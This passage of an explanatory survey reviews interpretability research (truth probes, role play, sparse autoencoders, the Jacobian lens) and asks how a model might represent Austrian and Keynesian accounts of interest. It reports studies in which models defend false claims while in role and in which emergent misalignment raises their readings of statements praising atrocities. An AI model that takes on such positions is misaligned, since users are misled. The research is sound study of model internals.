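| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Gemma's readings reversed even though another model had written the replies. They reversed in much the same way when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

The general facts were stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe classified general questions well in several contexts, including after the conversations. But general facts also kept a higher margin than questions on the topic in every layer they compared from about a third of the way through the model, where the probe could reliably detect factuality.

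The problem with the questions about consciousness is that the right answer depends on who "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious machine, answering "Yes" to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is true of the character. Questions about chakras avoid this problem unless they concern the model's claim to be a god. Questions about interest would avoid it too, because the reason a borrower pays £5 doesn't depend on which economist is speaking.

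### Both sides of an argument

In each of these conversations, the model moved towards one position and stayed there. The reversed readings could mean that the conversation had changed the model's assessment, or that the model was playing a character who held that position. To tell these explanations apart, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which one copy of a language model argues that they are both conscious and another copy argues that they aren't. Gemma plays both parts.

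After a few turns, the readings for questions about consciousness began to swing back and forth with the role Gemma was playing. By then, the prompt contained arguments from both sides, whichever role came next. If the arguments had gradually persuaded Gemma, the readings would probably have drifted towards one side or settled in the middle. The researchers concluded that the model was role-playing a position and that its knowledge or "beliefs" had not fundamentally changed.

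The swings may also have come from the latest speech rather than the model's role. When the model plays the copy that claims to be conscious, the most recent text also tends to make that claim. A researcher could separate the two by keeping the model in one role and taking the reading right after its opponent has spoken. If the reading still matched the side the model was arguing, the role would matter more than the latest claim.

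A comparison with fiction offers some evidence that the content of the text alone doesn't account for the change in the readings. The researchers used exchanges in which the user asks for a science fiction story and the model replies with one. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as Gemma, but still much less than after the conversations. Both that story and the conversations involved a conscious machine, but the model spoke as one only in the conversations. The stories and conversations also differed in wording and structure, so a closer comparison would put the same sentences about consciousness in both.

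The story result suggests that describing Keynes's theory would affect a truth probe less than arguing for it. A model summarizing *The General Theory*, like one telling a story, produces claims without presenting them as its own.

A change of role can also undo part of the effect. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticizes them. The added exchange moved the readings for chakra questions substantially, but not fully, back towards the correct answers. It also lowered the margin for general facts, which the researchers hadn't expected.

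The effect of steering can also change over a conversation. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that normally made the model more likely to say "Yes". Steering along it had the opposite effect on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation, but still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. These results don't show whether the factuality direction affects answers, because the researchers measured that direction after the answer had appeared.

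The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so size itself may not be the cause. The researchers also tried Qwen3 14B, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, and they could test it only on opposite day. Its readings reversed there too. The evidence from longer conversations therefore comes from one family of models and a few scripts, none about economics or politics.

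### Premises and instructions

A single sentence can also change a truth reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to a premise as a reasoner would. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that the northern hemisphere has winter in December should raise the reading for "December" and lower the one for "June".

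Readings of truth generally changed with the premises supplied. One probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when there were no premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But replacing the premises with random characters changed the probe's readings by about as much as the real premises had, and unrelated premises had nearly as large an effect. Training with premises reduced the error from random characters by roughly half and the error from unrelated premises by roughly a third. So a reading can change even when the model has been given no reason to change its assessment.

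The researchers also labelled some premises "incorrect". A model relying on what it learned in training would ignore the label, while one relying on the text would stop using the premise as support. Of the two versions of OLMo 7B they compared, the one trained to follow instructions relied more on the text in its later layers. Such a model might treat the claims in a long Keynesian speech as premises, even if it would treat some of them as false when they appeared alone.

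To test whether the direction plays a part in this reasoning, Schouten and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's representations of premises towards "false". The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers they contradicted rose. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's reasoning as well as recording its outcome. Another possible explanation for the conversations about consciousness and chakras, then, is that the readings represent what would be true if the earlier statements were true.

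Even asking a model to judge a statement can change the model's truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth directions for simple facts in the two formats were almost at right angles, but directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned. In some layers, probes trained on plain statements were much less accurate when the prompt included the question.

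Their results show that a complete reversal can have a trivial cause. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like the one about Paris ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", in almost exactly the wrong order. It had learned a pattern that depended on the word "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Lampinen and colleagues used one question format throughout, and their reversals continued through the later layers, so neither of these effects explains them. But researchers comparing an Austrian textbook with a Keynesian interview could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference in what the model treats as true.

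### Whether playing a role changes what the model treats as true

Murray Shanahan, one of Lampinen's co-authors, argued with other colleagues in 2023 that role play is the best way to understand the behaviour of dialogue systems. The philosopher David Chalmers has since discussed what kind of entity people address when they talk to a language model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses his distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has "realized" it, and tests where several ways of creating a persona fall between the two.

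Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B were each given 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. Each persona was paired with false statements that the person would have believed and other false statements, on the same topics, that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. If a truth probe measured only what the current speaker would accept, it should classify such statements as true under the Darwin persona.

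Readings of truth changed little when a model played a character. A prompt was enough to make Llama identify itself as the character every time. With all 15 personas, readings rose for false claims the character would have believed relative to false claims it would have rejected, but the two kinds of claim still had similar readings. Further training on 300 answers in character also had little effect. In Llama, it raised the readings of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When a user challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14.2 per cent of the time, and it often took the claim back while staying in character.

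Deeper training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself written in character, raised the readings by 0.124, and the model defended the claims 62.3 per cent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, behaves badly on many other subjects. Such training raised the readings of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28.

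These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the role-play explanation, because taking the role of someone who believed in the aether did not reverse the reading for the aether. The chakra conversation differed in that the model had spent several turns defending the claims in question, while a prompt about Darwin gives his identity, period and style. Another difference is that science has settled the question of the aether, while the political personas changed truth readings on disputed claims. The schools' explanations of interest are closer to those claims than to the aether, so their readings may be less stable.

 

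Other experiments suggest that a model can keep track of the facts while it pretends. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed in this setting. But a probe trained on all the study's datasets, including this one, worked well on all of them, so here too the failed transfer didn't rule out a shared direction.

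In the same study, probes trained on facts, such as the boiling point of water, also distinguished ethical actions, such as telling a jury the correct information, from unethical ones. Probes trained on ethical and unethical actions also worked on facts. A direction that works for both may represent something broader than truth, such as what a speaker would normally endorse. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one kind of truth, and steering with these was more effective than steering with the general ones.

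### Two accounts of interest in one model

Suppose a model argues for Keynes for several turns, and the reading for "interest is the reward for parting with liquidity" rises. If the model's belief has changed, the reading should stay high when the user asks for a neutral opinion. The model should also defend the claim, reason from it, and treat the Austrian explanation as mistaken for the rest of the conversation. The change might not last beyond that, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. A change of belief is the least likely explanation of the consciousness experiment, because the readings swung rapidly during the argument, although deeper training seems to produce something closer to one.

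If the model is playing a role, the reading should fall again when it switches to the Austrian side. The model could have both accounts available and move their claims along a single direction that represents what the current speaker accepts, as may happen with political personas. Claims that both schools accept, such as the arithmetic of a loan at 5 per cent, should not move, just as the general facts did not.

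The direction may instead represent which answer fits the conversation, and may never have represented truth. In that case, the swings would not show how the model assesses either theory. This explanation is compatible with role play, because what a speaker accepts isn't the same as what is true. Unlike a change of belief, both explanations allow for another direction that ranks the Austrian and Keynesian accounts the same way whichever side the model argues.

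Such a direction would be hard to identify in economics. Ying and colleagues could train a probe across honest and dishonest settings because they knew which statements were true, but economists don't agree on whether Keynes's explanation of interest is true. A researcher could train a probe on claims that both schools accept and claims that both reject, with the model speaking for each school in turn, and then apply it to the disputed claims. Even if its readings stayed the same whichever school the model spoke for, they might reflect which school's view is more common in the training texts. An unsupervised search would not need labels, but it could find one school's opinion, as it found Alice's.

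## What sparse autoencoders and other feature analyses show

The unsupervised search that found Alice's opinion looks for a single direction, so it can return one party's view and miss the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels, but it learns thousands or millions of directions. If a model represented the Austrian and Keynesian accounts of interest separately, a researcher could in principle find both among the features of one SAE.

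### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every feature from a model's activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from Anthropic. In their version, the strength of feature i for an activation x is

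f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i),

where w_i is a list of weights and c_i is a constant. The rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the average of

|x - x̂|² + λ Σ f_i(x) |d_i|

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how heavy it is. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, and researchers call the resulting list of strengths a sparse code.

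The penalty doesn't always keep the number of active features small. In Tam's first SAEs for congressional tweets, more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features were active for an average activation. She switched to a design called TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features (64 in her case) and sets the others to zero.

After training, the features have no names. Researchers usually label each one by showing a language model some texts where the feature is strongly active and some where it is weakly active, and asking what the first group has in common. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well a label fitted about 1,000 activations of its feature, on a scale from 0 to 3. For four features they selected as easy to interpret, the labels fitted the strongest activations very well and the weaker ones less well.

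Such scores test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Comparing rival schools also requires testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges is harder to measure. For example, an "interest rates" feature could get a perfect score on central bank announcements but be inactive where *Capital* discusses interest rates.

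### Comparing the schools' features

A researcher could compare the schools by collecting passages in which writers from each school explain why the borrower pays £5, and recording which features are active at the word "interest" and shortly after it.

| Possibility | Features for interest | Other active features |
|---|---|---|
| One representation for all schools | Active for every school | Much the same for every school |
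| Separate representations | Each active for one school only | Likely to differ |
| Shared core with different relations | Active for every school | Cash and bonds for Keynesians, patience and future goods for Austrians |

A simple way to measure overlap, which Lindsey and colleagues used for translations, is to divide the number of features active for both schools by the number active for either. If 20 features are active for the Austrian passages and 20 for the Keynesian ones, with 10 of them shared, the overlap is 10/30, or about 0.33. As before, the overlap between two random halves of one school's passages would provide a baseline.

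For the features that accompany interest, a measure from Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, would be useful. They calculate the interaction between features i and j as

I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij,

where ρ is the cosine between the two directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose the features for interest and cash have a cosine of 0.2 and an average product of 5. If both are active in 60 per cent of Keynesian activations and 4 per cent of Austrian ones, the interaction is 0.6 for the Keynesians and 0.04 for the Austrians.

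The cosine is the same for both schools because an SAE has only one direction per feature. An SAE trained on texts from all the schools therefore can't show the direction for interest moving closer to the direction for cash, as the semantic axes did when Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee rebuilt them for each persona. It can only show that the two features are active together more often or more strongly. This may only mean that Keynesians write about cash a lot. Recording the features before a passage mentions cash would reduce this problem.

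### One feature for several descriptions

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest SAE and was also active for pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the SAE only on text.

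A feature for errors in computer code is a closer parallel to the concept of interest, because it covered cases with few words in common. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and also on division by zero and invalid inputs to a function. It did not activate on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the feature's strength, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

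The code error feature was also the only code feature the researchers had found that clearly covered many programming languages. Simpler Python features were partly active for Java, a related language, but not for more distant ones such as Haskell. Schools of economics could show a similar pattern. Fisher adopted much of Böhm-Bawerk's theory, so their texts might activate features that Marx's do not.

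These examples show that a feature can be independent of language, medium and wording but, like translations, they involve no disagreement.

### Features for political sides

At layer 18, a classifier using features from Tam's SAEs correctly ranked 91.1 per cent of pairs of tweets from opposite parties, compared with 93.5 per cent for a probe on the original activations. By the last layer, both figures were about 94 per cent. The features therefore keep most of the information about party.

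Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five represented recognizable political themes, and each was active almost exclusively for one party. Two of the five were the features for attacks against the administration and for voting rights. For the other three, the 30 strongest tweets split 30 to 0, 29 to 1 and 28 to 2 between the parties. Another of the ten was active on hostile rhetoric from both parties, with a split of 16 to 14.

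Tam chose the features for their weight in predicting party. A taxation feature that was equally active for both parties would have little weight and would probably not make the list. So although the result looks like evidence for separate representations, it can't show whether the parties share features for the subjects they argue about. Her data could be used to find out, by taking only tweets about taxes and listing which features are active for both parties and which for only one.

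Another SAE learned features from congressional speeches. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the feature labels from earlier work by Movva and colleagues, including "Tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and "Tax relief or royalty relief". Critics of lower taxes tend to use the first kind of language and supporters the second, so the SAE seems to have learned separate features for two framings of similar policies. A more general taxation feature could still be active in both kinds of speech.

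### A map of one field

A list of features doesn't show how the concepts of a field are related. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a map of biology using public SAEs for one of Google's Gemma models. They began with features that were active on a biology textbook. They picked out promising ones by how widespread each feature was in the book, whether it was more typical of that book than of textbooks on world history and geology, and whether it was concentrated in particular chapters. They also checked each feature's label against sample sentences from all the books.

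They then linked features that tend to be active in the same sentences, paragraphs or chapters. The strength of the link between features a and b is

J_ab = C_ab / (C_aa + C_bb - C_ab),

where C_ab is the number of sentences in which both are active, and C_aa and C_bb are the numbers for each feature. If a feature for interest is active in 40 sentences, one for cash in 30 and both in 20, the link is 20/50, or 0.4. A second map connects features in layer 20 to the features they seem to support in layer 21. For this, Winnicki and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models the change from one layer to the next. They also labelled the links automatically with short descriptions of the relation.

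The first map placed material from the same chapter close together and revealed concepts that connect neighbouring topics. The researchers didn't use the chapters to lay out the map, but when selecting features they favoured those concentrated in a chapter. Some of the chapter structure therefore comes from the selection.

For economics, a researcher could select one set of features from the texts of all the schools and then map those features separately for each school, so that the neighbours of "interest" could be compared directly. Favouring features concentrated in one school's texts would build a difference between the schools into the maps. Links based on sentences would largely reflect which topics each school writes about, which a word count can also show. The map between layers could add more, for instance by showing whether features for cash and uncertainty support a later feature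 for interest in Keynesian passages while features for patience support it in Austrian ones.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a small SAE had one feature for interest and a large SAE trained on the same model had five, the difference would be in the SAEs rather than the model.

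Feature splitting could even make an additive representation look as if the model represented each concept separately for each school. Suppose a model has one direction for each of ten concepts and one for each of five schools, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Every activation is the sum of one concept direction and one school direction, so there is no interaction between concept and school. An SAE with 15 features could learn exactly these directions and reconstruct each activation from two features of strength 1, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with 50 features could instead learn one feature for each combination of concept and school and reconstruct each activation from a single feature of strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Neither SAE makes any reconstruction error, so an SAE with enough features gets a lower training loss by learning the combinations.

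A researcher would then find five features for interest, each active for one school, and might wrongly conclude that the model has five representations of interest. The researcher could catch this mistake by comparing the features' directions. Any two interest features would have a cosine of 0.5, as would any two features for the same school, while features that share neither concept nor school would have a cosine of 0. If the earlier decomposition were applied to the 50 directions, the interaction would be zero.

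David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, feature absorption, in 2024. A general feature is inactive in some cases that fit its label because a more specific feature already represents the general concept there. For example, if liquidity preference comes up only in passages about interest, the direction of the liquidity feature can include the direction for interest. The SAE then reduces its sparsity penalty by leaving the general interest feature inactive in those passages. A researcher would see an interest feature that seems to be shared by every school except the Keynesians. Costa and Tolooshams cite a 2026 analysis by Dorrell that attributes both splitting and absorption to this kind of penalty. A simple check would be to measure the model's activations on Keynesian passages along the interest feature's direction, even where the encoder gives the feature a strength of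 zero.

An SAE can also lack a feature for something the model can describe. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest SAE. About 65 per cent of that SAE's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They estimated that an SAE needs around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. "Agio" in Böhm-Bawerk's sense is probably so rare that most SAEs have no feature for it.

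A difference between schools could also be in the part of the activations that an SAE does not reconstruct, which was up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher who finds no difference in the features should therefore repeat the transfer tests on the reconstruction errors.

### Unstable features and curved concepts

Retraining an SAE on the same data can produce different features. Costa and Tolooshams cite three studies of this instability. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, arguing that many concepts form curves or surfaces rather than single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the circle for days of the week that earlier studies had reported, as well as a curved surface for colours. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed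 the model's predictions gradually.

Suppose an SAE covers a circle with six features spaced 60 degrees apart. Rotating all six by 30 degrees gives another set that reconstructs the circle equally well, but the closest match between features in the two sets has a cosine similarity of only 0.87. A researcher who compared the two SAEs feature by feature would find differences, although the concept hadn't changed.

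Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small group of features can span all of it, or many features can each cover a small region ("tiling"). In tests with artificial data, where each point combined several known shapes, SAEs came closest to the first way when about four features were active at a time. With more active features, several redundant ones covered the same region. SAEs trained on language models mostly produced a fragmented mixture of the two.

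The level of interest rates is a continuous quantity, and an SAE might split it into one feature for rates near zero, another for ordinary mortgage rates and another for the rates moneylenders charge. If Keynesian texts mostly discussed low rates and Marxist texts high ones, the two schools would seem to have different features for interest, even though their texts only covered different parts of the same scale.

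Bhalla and colleagues found that comparing features' directions isn't always enough to identify those that are parts of one concept, so they look for features that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. This method might group an Austrian and a Keynesian feature for interest, since the two would rarely be active together. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because some features respond to several things at once, but they think it is the best option until researchers develop alternatives to current SAEs.

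### Concepts that need more than one feature

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples it applies to and a feature's meaning as the set of examples that activate it. One feature can cover several concepts, and one concept can require several features. If each concept uses one or two features, ten features can represent up to 55 concepts, 10 with a single feature and 45 with a pair.

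The earlier crossed example shows why pairs matter. Austrian interest was at (3, 1), Keynesian interest at (3, -1), Austrian profit at (1, -1) and Keynesian profit at (1, 1), and no straight line separated the schools. But suppose an SAE has these two features:

f₁ = max(0, x₁ - x₂ - 1) and f₂ = max(0, 3 - x₁ + x₂).

Features f₁ and f₂ are both active for the two Austrian points. Only f₁ is active for Keynesian interest, and only f₂ is active for Keynesian profit. Together they identify the Austrian school exactly, but each feature alone would get a puzzling label such as "Austrian economics or Keynesian interest".

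Combining features doesn't always work. If interest were at 1 on a single coordinate in Austrian texts and at 3 in Keynesian texts, with profit at 2 in both, any group of such features that was active for both kinds of interest would also be active for profit. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that splitting can't make every concept separable. They expect it to be particularly difficult when one concept is part of another, as Keynesian interest is part of interest.

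### Features over a long text

The encoder processes the activation at each token separately, without looking at earlier tokens. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues objected in 2025 that this effectively assumes features behave the same way throughout a context. Each activation does carry information about earlier text, but the meaning of a direction can change as a conversation continues. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which factual and non-factual answers swapped places during an "opposite day" conversation. If a feature lay along that direction, a researcher who had labelled it "true statements" from ordinary texts would misread it later in the conversation.

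Political personas caused a smaller problem of this kind, when an SAE-based truth probe became less accurate under the conservative persona. Costa and Tolooshams mention newer designs, by Lubana, Bhalla and others, that take the order of a text into account. Before comparing schools, a researcher could check whether the interest feature still has the same effect on the model's answers after several pages of argument for one side.

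### Testing known concepts and finding unknown ones

SAEs have done poorly in some comparisons with simpler methods. According to Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than ones that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four other methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a given concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on SAEs after such results.

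Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. They argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for, such as when they want to learn which themes in a headline attract readers.

Whether a model represents interest the same way for Austrians and Keynesians is mostly a question about a known concept, so a direct transfer test is likely to be more reliable than a count of features. SAEs could help identify which other concepts accompany interest in each school, since these are harder to specify in advance. A researcher might expect cash and patience but not religion or war, for example. Probes and interventions could then test any associations found with the SAE.

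### Representations a model can put into words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different way to find shared representations. Instead of looking for directions that rebuild activations, the researchers looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word at some later point. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates

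J = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_t,

where h_t is the activation at position t in that layer and h_final,t' is the last-layer activation at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would affect the second, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Applying J to an activation, and then the model's usual final step, gives a list of the words that the activation tends to lead to. The logit lens skips J and works poorly in earlier layers.

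The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these word directions can produce. According to Anthropic, the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at any moment, and over 90% of the model's internal activity lies outside it. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

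To test whether one representation serves several tasks, researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. They then made the same swap for each question, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had used a separate representation of the country for each question, the swap should have changed at most one answer.

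This is good evidence for a shared representation, but the four questions are about undisputed facts. In a similar test for interest, researchers would ask a model to explain the £5 first as a Keynesian and then as an Austrian, and replace "interest" with "wages" in the same way both times. If the model then gave a Keynesian account of wages the first time and an Austrian account the second, both explanations would depend on the same representation of interest.

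The method would be less suited to finding differences between the schools, because it averages over a thousand prompts, which by design removes how a concept is used in any one context. A researcher could instead calculate J once from Keynesian texts and once from Austrian texts, then compare the two directions for "interest". The basic method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "liquidity preference" and "surplus value", although the paper describes extensions to phrases.

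A swap may also affect some tasks and not others. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, replacing "Keynes" with "Marx" might change which economist a model names as the author of a passage about interest, while its continuation of the passage stays Keynesian.
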